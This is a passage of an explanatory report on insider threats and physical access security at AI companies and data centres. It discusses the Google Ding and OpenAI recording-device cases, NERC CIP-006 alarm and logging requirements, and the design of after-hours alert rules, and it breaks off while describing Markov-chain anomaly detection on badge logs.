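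If the intern scanned her own badge and then Ding's at the same reader, the log would have shown the same two badges seconds apart on three separate days, which may have been a clue. If the system also recorded whether someone entered after each approved scan, it might have shown that no one entered after the second. But colleagues who arrive together often produce similar records, and the indictments do not say whether she also scanned her own badge.

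A biometric check would have stopped the scans because the intern could not have supplied Ding's fingerprint, whereas he could easily have told her a PIN. The log would then have correctly shown no badge entries for him, but this would not have revealed that he was in China, because a remote login with no badge entry looks like an ordinary day of working from home. His manager might have noticed an empty desk, but that is a much weaker safeguard than a security alert.

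Exit badge readers would have added little, because someone willing to scan another person's badge in can usually scan it out too. They would have helped only if the intern had forgotten to scan out. The log would then have shown Ding in the building for two days, and a system with anti-passback would have refused his badge on 6 December until someone corrected the missing exit.

Travel records have a similar weakness. Google's rule about reporting work from abroad relied on employees' honesty, and a company's booking system does not cover private trips. Google did not know that on 14 December Ding had booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for January. Leave records would have exposed the scans if he had requested time off, but then he would not have needed the scans. Travel records are more useful for protecting honest employees. If someone has told the company they are abroad and their badge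 opens a door in their home country, another person very likely has the badge.

### The copying and the court case

None of these checks would have stopped the main theft, which ended seven months before the first known false scan. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, Ding pasted material from Google's internal documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The Department of Justice counted more than 1,000 files. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that the pasting removed details such as the author and the original folder, which Google's monitoring software relied on to flag transfers.

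Catching the false scans early might still have limited the damage. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. That was after the third scan and after Fuller had closed the case.

Prosecutors used the badge scan at trial as evidence of deceit, although none of the charges concerned it. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that they told the jury about it in their opening statement. The defence said Ding had copied the notes for his own use and never passed them to anyone.

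On 29 January 2026, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the trade-secret convictions but overturned the espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

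On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026) reported the sentence in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* for the legal news service MLex. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), which draws on Reuters, gives the same terms. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

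## OpenAI, 2026: a recording device in an executive conference room

On 30 September 2026, a security team at OpenAI found a small audio recorder behind the television in a San Francisco conference room that executives used. Federal prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, of planting it. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet tested the evidence against him.

In the Google case, video showed that the badge log was wrong. Press accounts of the charges in the OpenAI case describe video, software queries and the recorder, but mention no badge records, even though prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter the room.

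### From the installation to the trial date

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI in July 2025. The FBI alleges that from 24 to 30 September, in the days before the discovery, he used his wife's chatbot account to ask about building, installing and encrypting audio recorders (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). He also allegedly used a "productivity tool", presumably an internal OpenAI one, to look up meeting rooms, their calendars and the places where executives met.

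OpenAI concluded that someone installed the recorder around 28 September, though press accounts do not explain how it arrived at that date. Two days later, the company's technical surveillance countermeasures team, which looks for hidden listening devices, found it during a sweep of the room. The recorder was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of the television.

OpenAI described the device as sophisticated, with strong encryption and a data transfer method meant to evade monitoring. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) identifies the hardware as a thumb-sized circuit board that sells for $13.99. Both descriptions may be right, because the sophistication could be in the software.

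OpenAI told the FBI about the recorder. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the conference room had no camera when the recorder was placed there, and that OpenAI then added one. Prosecutors say the new camera filmed Alfozan on 5 October as he came in and looked behind the television, but the recorder was no longer there.

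They also say that he left a bag in a printer room that day, and that security staff searched it, found his wallet and a second, similar recorder, and removed the recorder. TechSpot reports that he later collected the bag from lost and found. He said that a credit card, about $500 and two AirPods were missing, but did not mention the recorder.

OpenAI dismissed Alfozan on 9 October, and the FBI arrested him the same day. He had been due to fly to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket on 12 October for parental leave, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). His lawyer called the arrest a surprise, as Forlini reported in *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (2026).

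Alfozan faces one count of intercepting private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He is not charged with espionage. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria, who also presided over the Google case, set the trial for 20 January 2027. On 24 November, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes him as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now."

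### What the evidence covers

| Record | What prosecutors say it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Office video from September | Alfozan near the room about six times | Whether he went in |
| Video inside the room, 5 October | Alfozan looking behind the television | Who had plugged in the recorder a week earlier |
| Productivity-tool queries | Searches for rooms, calendars and executive meetings | Why he wanted the information |
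| Chatbot prompts | Questions about building and encrypting a recorder | Who typed them, since the account was his wife's |
| Bag left in the printer room | A second recorder, found with his wallet | What either recorder had captured |
| Audio files on his computer | Conversations at OpenAI throughout September | Which rooms and devices they came from |

The September video is weak evidence by itself. Someone who sits nearby might pass a conference room six times in a day, and press accounts do not say where Alfozan sat or how often his colleagues walked past. The footage from 5 October is much stronger evidence, because few people have a reason to look behind a television in a room they are not supposed to enter. TechSpot also reports that some of the chatbot prompts contained the device's MAC address, a number that identifies a piece of hardware on a network. If that is right, the address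 links the prompts to a particular recorder.

Badge records may be missing from these accounts because the room had no reader or because its log contained nothing useful. Prosecutors may also have had badge records but not needed them, since a criminal complaint only has to establish probable cause. OpenAI says its AI models helped to identify the employee, but it has not published the data they used, which could have included badge entries. More may come out before the trial. At the November hearing, Chhabria said he was worried that the defence was not receiving all the evidence it should.

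Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, says prosecutors found hundreds of files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September. A recorder installed on 28 September could not have made most of those recordings. He might have used another device, placed the same one earlier, or recorded meetings he attended. Investigators who searched the access log only around 28 September could therefore miss relevant entries.

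Prosecutors say many of the recordings include discussions of possible trade secrets. The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. In October, OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement did not cover conversations, which can reveal research ideas.

### Interior rooms without door records

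It is not publicly known whether the conference room had its own badge reader. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's coverage, calls the room restricted but does not explain how OpenAI restricted it. "No authority to access" could mean that Alfozan's badge would not have unlocked the door, or that company rules barred him from a room with an ordinary door.

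Many offices put badge readers at the building entrance and on each floor but not on meeting rooms, because people go in and out of them all day. The log then shows only who was in the wider area, as in a data hall with no readers on its racks. If 300 people badge onto a floor over two days and 25 have reason to use the executive conference room, a reader on that room would cut the list to perhaps 25 names, plus anyone whose badge it had refused.

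In a case like this one, the useful log entries would be the refusals, which would identify any employee who tried a valid badge without rights to the room. Whether anyone noticed them would depend on the alarm settings. Staff often try the wrong door by mistake, so an alert for every refusal would produce too many to act on, but alerts for two or three sensitive rooms would be manageable.

But someone whose badge is refused can still get in by tailgating, through a propped door or on a borrowed badge. None of these leaves an entry under their own name, so an alarm for "entry by an employee without rights to this room" is hard to build from badge data alone. If an administrator has given the person rights by mistake, the entry looks normal.

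An interior room can be monitored more cheaply with a contact sensor on the door and a corridor camera facing it. The sensor records when the door opened, and the camera shows who opened it. At OpenAI, this could have provided evidence of whether Alfozan, who was filmed "near" the room, went in. It also avoids putting a camera inside the room, which might capture whiteboards and screens and would give an attacker another device to take over.

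A correlation rule could also compare door openings with the room calendar and report any that happened when nobody had booked the room. Cleaners, technicians and people stepping in to take a call would trigger it, so its reports would work better as a list for someone to check against video than as alarms.

Alfozan's productivity-tool queries were another possible warning. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a summary of the Justice Department's release, says he made several about buildings, rooms and calendars before 28 September. Office workers look up meeting rooms every day, so the queries would probably have meant little at the time. They became informative once there was a recorder in one of the rooms, which is a good reason to keep query logs for at least as long as door logs.

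### What a sweep adds

A physical sweep can find a device without revealing who brought it in. If the team found nothing on one visit and a recorder on the next, someone probably planted it between the two visits, so the access log entries from that period are the ones to read first.

The time a device stays in place depends on how often the team sweeps and how good it is at finding things. Suppose it sweeps every *T* days, and each sweep has a probability *q* of finding a device that is there. A device planted at a random moment waits *T*/2 days on average for the first sweep, and every miss adds another *T* days. The average time before discovery is:

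*T*/2 + *T*(1 − *q*)/*q* = *T*(1/*q* − 1/2)

With weekly sweeps and an 80% chance of success each time, that comes to about five days, and with a sweep every 30 days, more than three weeks. The real figures would be higher, because the formula is for independent sweeps, and a recorder hidden well enough to escape one sweep will probably escape the next. According to ABC News, prosecutors say that Alfozan set up the device so that it would not show in the television's settings.

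If OpenAI's date is right, its team found the recorder very quickly, after about two days. OpenAI has not said how often it sweeps or when it had last checked that room, so the quick discovery could be due to frequent sweeps or to luck.

Two days would also have been enough to record many meetings. Sweeps limit how long a device can record, whereas door controls may stop someone from planting it. A site that relies on sweeps because its meeting rooms have no readers has to accept that a device will record for some time before it is found.

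### The entry on 5 October

The least clear part of the case is how Alfozan could have entered the room five days after OpenAI found the recorder. Forlini calls the alleged entry evidence of "a continued breakdown in security". OpenAI told Fortune that it restricted his access to systems and parts of the office, suspended his network access, put him on leave and took back his work equipment. It also said it worked with the FBI on when to dismiss him, to avoid disrupting the investigation. According to TechSpot, OpenAI disabled his access "gradually". None of these accounts gives dates for any of the steps.

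The order of events may explain it. OpenAI has not said when it identified Alfozan. If it did not suspect him until the new camera filmed him, or until security staff opened the bag containing his wallet, it had no suspect whose rights it could withdraw before 5 October. Even if it had identified him earlier, the restrictions may have started later. He was apparently moving around the office with a bag that day, which would be odd for someone already on leave.

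OpenAI may also have left some of his access in place to avoid alerting him. If his badge had suddenly stopped working, he might have realised that something had happened and destroyed evidence or left the country. The new camera is consistent with an attempt to see who came back for the recorder. But OpenAI's statement about coordinating with the FBI was about the timing of his dismissal, and it does not establish that anyone deliberately let him reach the conference room.

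It is also possible that the restrictions were in force but did not cover that room. OpenAI said it had restricted "parts of the office", without naming them. Prosecutors say Alfozan never had authority to enter the conference room, so there may have been no access right for OpenAI to revoke. If the room had no reader, only keeping him off the floor or out of the building would have stopped him. Even with a reader on the door, he could have followed somebody in.

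The public evidence does not show which of these happened, and more than one may be true. The badge log could rule some out, because it should show which doors still accepted his badge on 5 October and when an administrator changed his access rights.

After that day, there was less to gain from secrecy because, if prosecutors are right, Alfozan had looked for one recorder and found it gone, and at some point he got back a bag from which the other was missing. He was arrested four days later. It is not public whether he could still enter the building during those four days, which matters more for judging OpenAI's response than the entry on 5 October.

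A company in this position can restrict a suspect's badge without cancelling it, starting with the most sensitive areas, such as rooms with access to model weights. The access log shows which doors the suspect has not used for months, and the suspect is unlikely to notice losing those. For the doors the badge still opens, the system can send security staff a silent alert whenever the badge is used.

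The company should decide on network and building access together. Linwei Ding used a guest badge to enter Google's campus after he had lost his network access. Silent alerts would also miss temporary badges unless they covered every badge in the suspect's name, and they cannot cover a room without a badge reader. Somebody has to watch that room's camera live, or the company has to move its confidential meetings elsewhere until the investigation ends.

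## The North American electricity grid: alarms for unauthorised and after-hours entry

Companies that run the high-voltage electricity grid in the United States and much of Canada must alert designated staff within 15 minutes of detecting an unauthorised entry to rooms that house important control computers. Google and OpenAI, by contrast, can decide for themselves how quickly a door alarm has to reach someone who can act on it.

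The limit comes from CIP-006, the physical security standard of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC writes reliability standards for the grid, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States, and regional bodies investigate violations. CIP-006 does not cover an AI data centre merely because it uses a lot of electricity, but the standard is a useful model for one because it sets numerical requirements for alarms and logs, and because published violations show how such systems fail in practice.

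### The version in force

The current version of the standard is CIP-006-6, although some guides still cite its predecessor, CIP-006-5. Romero notes in *CMEP IP*, an article for the regional body in Texas, that enforcers added the first requirement of CIP-006-6 to their priorities for 2026.

CIP-006-7.1 will replace the current standard. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved it in March 2026, in a package of 11 standards that make it easier for grid companies to run several virtual computers on shared hardware. The package takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, another regional body, and *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator. Companies may switch early, at six, 12 or 18 months after FERC's order took effect, so the first could switch around the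 end of 2026.

At present, a company whose equipment cannot do what a standard requires has to apply for an exception on grounds of technical feasibility. Under the new package, it can decide for itself that a system lacks the capability and choose an equally effective alternative. FERC was concerned that regulators would lose track of these exceptions, so it ordered NERC to set criteria for them and make companies report them.

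### Alarms, logs, visitors and tests

CIP-006-6 applies to Physical Security Perimeters. Romero (2026), in *CIP-006-6 R1 Physical Security*, defines these as the physical borders around places that contain the grid's control computers or the systems that control and monitor electronic access to them. The alarm and logging duties below cover perimeters around the more important computers.

| Subject | What the company must do | What the standard leaves open |
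|---|---|---|
| Entry points | Monitor them for unauthorised access | Which sensors to use |
| Alarms | Alert the staff named in its incident response plan within 15 minutes of detection | How soon anyone must arrive |
| Entry log | Identify each person who enters without an escort, with the date and time | When that person left |
| Visitors | Escort them throughout, and log their name, their contact, and the times of first entry and last exit | Any comings and goings in between |
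| Retention | Keep entry and visitor logs for at least 90 days | How long to keep video |
| Testing | Maintain and test door equipment at least once every 24 months | How to catch a fault between tests |

The 15-minute limit starts at detection, which may come well after the entry. If someone forces a door at 02:00 and the system detects it at 02:20, the company has until 02:35 to send the alert. The limit covers only the alert, so a guard could arrive an hour later without breaching it. US rules for rooms that hold classified material do set response times.

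The standard requires an alarm for unauthorised entry at any hour, with no separate requirement for after-hours entry. If an employee with valid access rights enters at 2 a.m., the standard does not require an alarm unless the company's own rules limit that employee's hours.

Enforcers treat gaps in the log as violations even when nobody has done any harm. Law firm White & Case's *NERC Case Notes* summarise published violations, which NERC usually releases without naming the company. In one case under an older version of the standard, a cleaning contractor used someone else's badge to enter a protected area. The contractor was authorised to enter alone, but White & Case reports that this was still a violation because the log no longer showed who had entered. In another violation, a visitor stayed with an escort throughout but left without logging out.

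Keeping logs for 90 days would have been enough for the false badge scans at Google, but not for a theft that went undiscovered for a year. Logs can also be lost without anyone deciding to delete them. Three related companies found gaps in the Windows security logs of the computers that ran their door systems, where a Windows setting had overwritten old entries.

The testing interval is the weakest of the figures. If an alarm fails at a random moment between two tests 24 months apart, it stays broken for a year on average. In *Physical Security Common Failure Points*, Hattery (2023), counsel for ReliabilityFirst, advises companies to test more often and under varied conditions, such as after a cold restart. Testing after a restart is useful because door systems sometimes come back from a power cut with older settings, including out-of-date access lists, so a badge that an administrator cancelled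 last week might work again.

### A broken latch

In one violation of CIP-006-6, a cleaning contractor who was not authorised to enter a protected room alone swiped a badge at its door. The door opened because its broken latch had not caught after the previous person used it. A forced-entry alarm went off immediately. Security staff responded promptly, found no malicious activity and ordered a repair.

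The company reported the incident to SERC, the regional body for much of the south-eastern United States. It then found that other doors had failed and that one employee without access rights had entered as a colleague came out. The incidents lasted between 13 seconds and 12 minutes. SERC judged the risk minimal, and the published penalty was $95,000. White & Case lists the same figure for a second violation in the same case, in which employees left visitors unescorted, so the $95,000 probably covers both.

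The alarms worked in this case, but the company still broke the rule because its doors let unauthorised people in, despite its quick response. If the AI data hall in the first example had the same fault, the log would record a refusal at the reader followed by a forced door, and anyone who searched only for granted entries would miss the contractor.

### How a controller recognises a forced door

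A controller infers a break-in by comparing the door sensor's reading with the state of the lock and the times when it last granted access and last received an exit request.

| What the door does | Recent grant or exit request | Lock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens | Grant | Released | Normal entry |
| Opens | Exit request | Released, or opened by the inside handle | Normal exit |
| Opens | Neither | Engaged | Alarm: door forced |
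| Opens | Neither | Unlocked by a timetable or the fire system | No alarm |
| Stays open too long | Either | Any | Alarm: door held open |
| Closes | Either | Does not engage | Fault: door not secured |

Suppose the door opens at time *t*, the last grant was at time *g*, and the last exit request was at time *x*. If the lock should be engaged, the controller raises a forced-door alarm when

*t* − *g* > *w₁* and *t* − *x* > *w₂*

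where *w₁* and *w₂* are the delays that the site allows after a grant and after an exit request. With both set to five seconds, a grant at 02:14:07 covers an opening at 02:14:10 but not one at 02:14:15.

This test can give wrong results. A guard who opens the door with a metal key will set off a forced-door alarm, because the controller has no record of granting access. An intruder may be able to trigger a motion sensor on the inside by pushing something through a gap around the door, and the log will then show an ordinary exit. A push bar is harder to trigger from outside. Sites that keep motion sensors can point a camera at the inside of the door and check for logged exits in which nobody came out.

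Detecting the case in the last row of the table requires a sensor on the latch or bolt. Without one, a door that is shut but not latched looks like a secure door until somebody pulls it, as the contractor did.

For safety, some doors have to open from the inside without a badge. White & Case describes a case in the western United States in which emergency release handles let people through several doors into protected areas without authentication. Using a handle set off an alarm and a security response, which reduced the risk. The same company had failed to monitor windows and hatches while its motion sensors were switched off.

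### Doors held open, repeated refusals and double entries

A ten-second limit on how long a door can stay open would set off the alarm for many people pushing trolleys, while a five-minute limit would give an intruder plenty of time. Many sites could manage with a limit of about 30 seconds, a buzzer at the door after 20, and a longer limit that staff switch on for deliveries. Even 30 seconds leaves time for tailgating, since fifteen people could enter without setting off the alarm if one walked through every two seconds.

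An unsecured door to a room that houses an access control system can endanger every door the system controls. CIP-006-6 separately requires monitoring of the system itself for unauthorised physical access, with the same 15-minute limit for alerts. In 2018, the regional body for the north-east published a case about a room that housed part of a company's access control system. On three occasions someone had propped the door open or disabled its latch, for between 1 hour 54 minutes and 7 hours 38 minutes. The investigation began after staff raised a concern. The company paid no penalty, partly because it had reported the problem itself and there was no sign of tampering. A held-open timer would have detected a propped door, but if someone had disabled the latch and then shut the door, only a latch sensor would have detected it.

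A single refused badge usually means very little. The pattern of refusals is more useful:

- Three refusals of one badge at one reader within a minute suggest a mistyped PIN or a damaged card, and the operator can simply phone the holder.
- Refusals of one badge at three different doors within ten minutes suggest that someone is trying doors to see which will open.
- Refusals of many unknown badge numbers at one reader suggest a faulty reader or somebody guessing numbers.

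An alarm rule for refused entry attempts needs to count them by badge, by reader and by area. The counts should also reset slowly, because if they return to zero after five minutes, an intruder can try two doors, wait six minutes and try two more without triggering the alarm.

Nobody can enter an area twice without leaving in between, so a log that shows this must be inaccurate. The badge holder may have followed a colleague out without badging, someone else may be using the badge, or there may be two copies of it. Anti-passback systems can either refuse the second entry or allow it and raise an alarm. Refusal gives stronger protection, but it locks out people who followed a colleague through the exit without badging. It also causes problems after an evacuation, because people leave through the fire doors and the system still counts them as inside. Someone has to reset those records before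 staff return, and a person with a stolen badge could use that moment to get in.

### Building an after-hours rule

CIP-006-6 has no after-hours rule, so a company that wants one has to create its own. Forced-door logic won't detect someone who enters after hours with a valid badge, because the door works normally. The system has to determine whether that person has a reason to be in that area at that time, which requires five pieces of information.

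| Information | Where the system gets it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The list of badge holders | Someone else has the badge |
| Area | The reader's label | One reader covers several rooms |
| Time | The controller's clock and the person's shift | Two people swapped shifts and told nobody |
| Work order | The maintenance system | The order covers a whole building or has no end time |
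| Companion | Recent entries by other people with rights to the area | The companion has left without badging out |

Let *H* mean that the entry falls within the person's normal hours for the area, and *W* that an approved work order names this person, this area and this time. Let *Q* mean that the area requires a companion at that hour, and *C* that one is there. The system raises an alert when

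(not *H* and not *W*) or (*Q* and not *C*)

An engineer on the night shift satisfies *H* and needs no work order. Someone called in at night for a repair satisfies *W*. If the area requires a companion, both still need one.

The definition of *W* has to be strict. If the system accepts an order like "maintenance, building 2, March" for everyone on the maintenance team, that order will silence the alert for a month. An order should name one or two people and a few racks, and expire within hours.

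Companions rarely arrive at the same instant, so the rule needs a grace period of perhaps a minute. For the most sensitive rooms, the controller can keep the door locked until two people have presented credentials. Neither method works if one person holds both badges, unless the door also checks fingerprints.

The site also has to choose whether to refuse an entry that breaks the rule or allow it and raise an alert. Refusing may keep out the one technician who can stop a cooling failure from destroying equipment. A reasonable compromise is to allow entry to the outer hall with an alert, but refuse entry to the cages that hold model weights.

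### A technician at 02:14

Suppose an AI data hall in Texas uses this compromise and requires two people at night. At 02:14 on a winter night, a technician, M. Keller, badges in. Keller has round-the-clock access in case of breakdowns but is not on shift, and there is no work order. The names and times are invented.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:14:07 | The controller accepts Keller's badge, and the door opens three seconds later |
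| 02:14:12 | The system finds no shift and no work order, and sends an alert to the security operator |
| 02:14:40 | The operator acknowledges the alert |
| 02:15:10 | The grace period ends without a companion, and the system adds this to the alert |
| 02:15:40 | The operator has watched the video: one person came in, resembles Keller's photograph, and walked to row C |
| 02:16 | The operator sends a guard and then phones Keller |
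| 02:17 | Keller says that a power supply has failed and the shift lead asked for a replacement |
| 02:18 | The operator calls the shift lead on the number in the staff directory and gets no answer |
| 02:21 | The duty manager says that nobody has reported a repair |
| 02:24 | The guard reaches the hall and asks Keller to stop work and step outside |
| 02:31 | The shift lead calls back and confirms the request |
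| 02:40 | The duty manager opens an emergency work order, and Keller goes back in with a second technician |
| 03:10 | Both leave, after the second technician has checked the rack against the work order |
| 03:25 | The operator writes the closing report |
| 09:30 | The site security manager reads the report, watches the video and signs it off |

CIP-006-6 might not have required a grid company to raise an alarm here, since Keller was authorised in the badge system to enter alone. The alert exists only because the site added its own rule.

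Keller was alone in the hall for almost ten minutes. Copying a terabyte at one gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes, so the alert would have brought the guard in time to interrupt a thief copying a large model onto a portable drive. But someone can pull a drive out of a server in seconds, so locks on the racks have to protect the drives until the guard arrives.

If the alert had taken the full 15 minutes that CIP-006-6 allows, it would have reached the operator at about 02:29. A guard who left two minutes later and needed eight minutes to reach the hall would have arrived at 02:39. In a large data centre, the walk may take longer than the rest of the response, so putting a guard closer to the hall at night might save more time than installing faster software.

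The order of the steps matters too. The operator sent the guard before phoning anyone. Waiting for the duty manager's answer at 02:21 would have delayed the guard's arrival by five minutes, to 02:29. The explanation will usually turn out to be innocent, so sending a guard early will usually waste the guard's time. Getting there five minutes sooner justifies that at a room that holds model weights, but it may not at a storeroom.

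The operator checks the video before phoning because the two checks can give conflicting results. If the video had shown a stranger, calling Keller's mobile might have woken Keller at home, and the operator would have learned that someone else had the badge. If it had shown two people, the guard would have needed help. The operator should also ignore any phone number offered by the person in the hall, since an accomplice could answer it.

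Keller's explanation was true, but the guard was right to stop the work. At 02:24, nobody with authority had confirmed the explanation, and the hall's two-person rule applied regardless. Stopping the work delayed the repair by 16 minutes. If the fault had been urgent, the guard could have stayed and acted as the second person until another technician arrived, though a guard is unlikely to notice if someone replaces the wrong part.

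### What the closing report should contain

An operator who can close an alert by clicking "false alarm" will tend to do so. The site then cannot tell a broken sensor from an employee who ignores the rules, and the two need different remedies. The best category for Keller's case is legitimate work without a work order.

The report should give the sequence number of the original access event, the name of everyone who handled the alert, and the time of each step. It should separate what the operator saw from what others told them. For example, it should record "Keller replaced a power supply" as a claim by Keller and the second technician, and "Video shows one person entering with a tool bag" as an observation that a reviewer can check.

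The operator should also save the video at once, because the normal retention period may be much shorter than an investigation. Writing the report must not change the original event record, and any later correction should be a new entry with its author's name.

Someone other than the operator should then approve the closure. This takes a few minutes per alert and is separate from routine log review, in which staff look through entries that may never have triggered one. The reviewer in Keller's case should ask why the shift lead arranged a repair by phone without a work order. If this has happened five times that month, the site has a problem with its work orders that disciplining Keller will not fix.

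### If the operator ignores the alert

In a case that SERC published in 2014, a grid company left the doors to its server room and operations centres unlocked for more than nine hours after a fire drill. Two contractors without access rights went in. White & Case reports that no one received the alarm or responded to it immediately. Cameras and electronic logging were working throughout, so the company could reconstruct the events afterwards. The $250,000 penalty covered 27 violations in total.

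Hattery calls the more common problem "alarm apathy". Several companies in his region receive false alarms from their protected areas every day, some at remote sites where they may have to send staff. Staff who have answered hundreds of false alarms stop expecting the next one to be real. He advises companies to investigate every alarm promptly and review their recent response times. He also advises them to remove unnecessary notifications from the operator's screen, which makes prompt investigation feasible.

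A site can also plan for an operator who is asleep, overwhelmed or away from the desk. In the data hall example, an alert that nobody had acknowledged by 02:16 could go to the supervisor's phone. By 02:18 the system could call the guards directly, and by 02:24 it could reach a manager at another site, still within 15 minutes of the entry.

A tired operator may acknowledge an alarm just to stop the noise, so each later step needs its own time limit. If no video check is recorded within three minutes, or no guard response within five, the alert should go to the next person even though the operator has acknowledged it.

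Alerts can also fail to reach the operator. At one grid company, failures of the access server and similar problems interrupted monitoring six times. The server outages lasted between ten minutes and four hours. An empty screen looks the same whether nothing is happening or the server has stopped, so the server should send a regular signal to a separate system that raises an alarm if the signal stops.

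### If the operator is the intruder

A security operator has unusual control over what other people notice. An operator who wants to enter the data hall, or help someone else enter, can acknowledge the alert, describe an innocent video clip and write a plausible report, all within the time limits above.

The simplest defence is to send some alerts to two people who do not work together. These should include any alert about an operator's own badge, any entry to the control room or to the room that houses the door system, and any after-hours entry to an area containing model weights. The second person could work at another site, which would make it harder for the two to become friends or for one intruder to threaten both.

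Operators also should not be able to change the rules they enforce. If the same account can answer an alert, add a work order and alter someone's shift, its user can make an entry look normal before it happens. In Keller's case, the duty manager opened the emergency work order, which the operator could not have done. The system should also record when each order was created, so that reviewers can check any order created after the entry it covers, such as one created at 02:20 for an entry at 02:14.

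These measures don't stop an operator and a manager who act together, but they do mean that the operator needs an accomplice, whose name will appear in the records. Guarding against an administrator who can rewrite the records is harder, and requires a log in which changes are evident.

### Holidays, shifts and time zones

A rule based on normal hours needs a calendar for each site, since one calendar cannot cover sites in several countries. If a public holiday is missing from the calendar, the system treats it as an ordinary working day, and an employee can enter an empty building at eleven in the morning without triggering an alert. The company may also have to decide which holidays apply to a contractor from abroad.

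Software that checks whether an entry time falls between the start and end of a shift will reject every entry for a night shift from 22:00 to 06:00, because no time of day is both later than 22:00 and earlier than 06:00. For a shift that crosses midnight, the software should instead check whether the time is after the start *or* before the end. It should also account for the change of day, since an entry at 02:14 on Saturday may belong to Friday's shift.

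People arrive early and leave late, so a site will probably want to allow about half an hour on either side of a shift. At the handover, two full teams may be in the building, which makes a stranger easier to overlook. The operators change over too, so an open alert should pass to a named person on the next shift. Otherwise, each team may assume the other is dealing with it.

An after-hours rule that checks only entries will also miss anyone who enters on time and stays late. If Keller had entered at 21:50, finished a shift at 22:00 and stayed until 03:00, the rule would have had no late entry to detect. To catch this, the site needs exit readers and a rule that lists everyone still inside an hour after their shift ends.

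A time zone mismatch can stop the after-hours rule from raising an alarm. Many systems record events in UTC, and in winter 02:14 in Texas is 08:14 UTC. If an administrator sets normal hours of 08:00 to 18:00 and the software compares them with the UTC time, it treats Keller's entry as within normal hours. The system should store the time in UTC but apply the rule in the site's local time, including changes for summer time. An operator who watches several sites from another time zone should see both times.

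### Emergency repairs and suppressed alarms

Equipment fails at night, and staff who have to wait until morning for a work order will soon start ignoring the system. A duty manager should be able to open an emergency order by phone in a minute or two. The order should list the people and racks involved, expire after perhaps four hours, and go to another manager for review the next day. An intruder could cause a fault to justify a visit, so the reviewer should check how the fault began as well as who repaired it.

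Fires and power cuts are more difficult because the doors may stop working normally. White & Case reports that after a fire cut the power at one generating complex, card readers lost proper contact with the company's security computer and admitted anyone with a company badge. People must be able to get out in a fire, but a site can configure its inner doors to stay locked from the outside when they lose contact with the server. Hattery urges companies to know in advance how each door will behave. Until the system recovers, a guard at the door can keep a written log.

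The fire drill left doors unlocked for nine hours, so after any drill or evacuation somebody should check each protected door by hand and record that it has locked. The system can also raise an alarm if a door is still unlocked, say, 30 minutes after the fire panel returns to normal.

Operators sometimes need to suppress an alarm, for instance while a contractor repairs a door or a team moves forty servers through it. They may then forget to turn it back on. One of the six monitoring failures mentioned above involved a cabinet whose alarm nobody had rearmed. Each suppression should therefore cover only one door, have a recorded reason, and end automatically. The log should still record every opening while the alarm is suppressed. For the most sensitive areas, a second person should have to approve the suppression, and the system should notify someone outside the control room.

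Finally, a site has to test the whole process, from the alarm to the guard's arrival. One grid company had never verified that the alarms at two of its 19 entry points would notify the right staff, and agreed to pay $8,000 to settle that and other violations. According to White & Case, the alarms turned out to work. Hattery recommends walking round the site to check that doors are secure, set off alarms deliberately and see what the cameras cover. A site can test an after-hours rule in a similar way, by sending an employee with a valid badge but no work order into the data hall at two in the morning, without warning the operator, and timing how long a guard takes to arrive.

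## Experiments in detecting suspicious movement from badge records

The alarms in the grid standard depend on rules written in advance. An employee who opens a door with a valid badge during normal hours breaks none of them, even if that employee has never had a reason to go there. Software can look for such movement by learning from old logs how people usually move around a building and flagging departures from that pattern. Researchers have tried this on door records from a railway station and a few office buildings. It picks out unusual movement, but there is very little public evidence that it catches real thieves, and false alarms are a serious problem.

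### Learning how each person moves

The most detailed test used card records from the staff doors of a working railway station. *Data-Driven Model-Based Detection of Malicious Insiders via Physical Access Logs* (Cheh, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, and *Protecting Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Cyber, Physical, and Socio-Technical Models* (Cheh, 2019) gives a fuller account of the results. The data cover June 2016 to August 2017, when 590 people tapped their cards 141,357 times at the station, which had 62 rooms.

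Cheh modelled each person's movement as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next step depends only on where the person is now. The software estimates that chance by counting:

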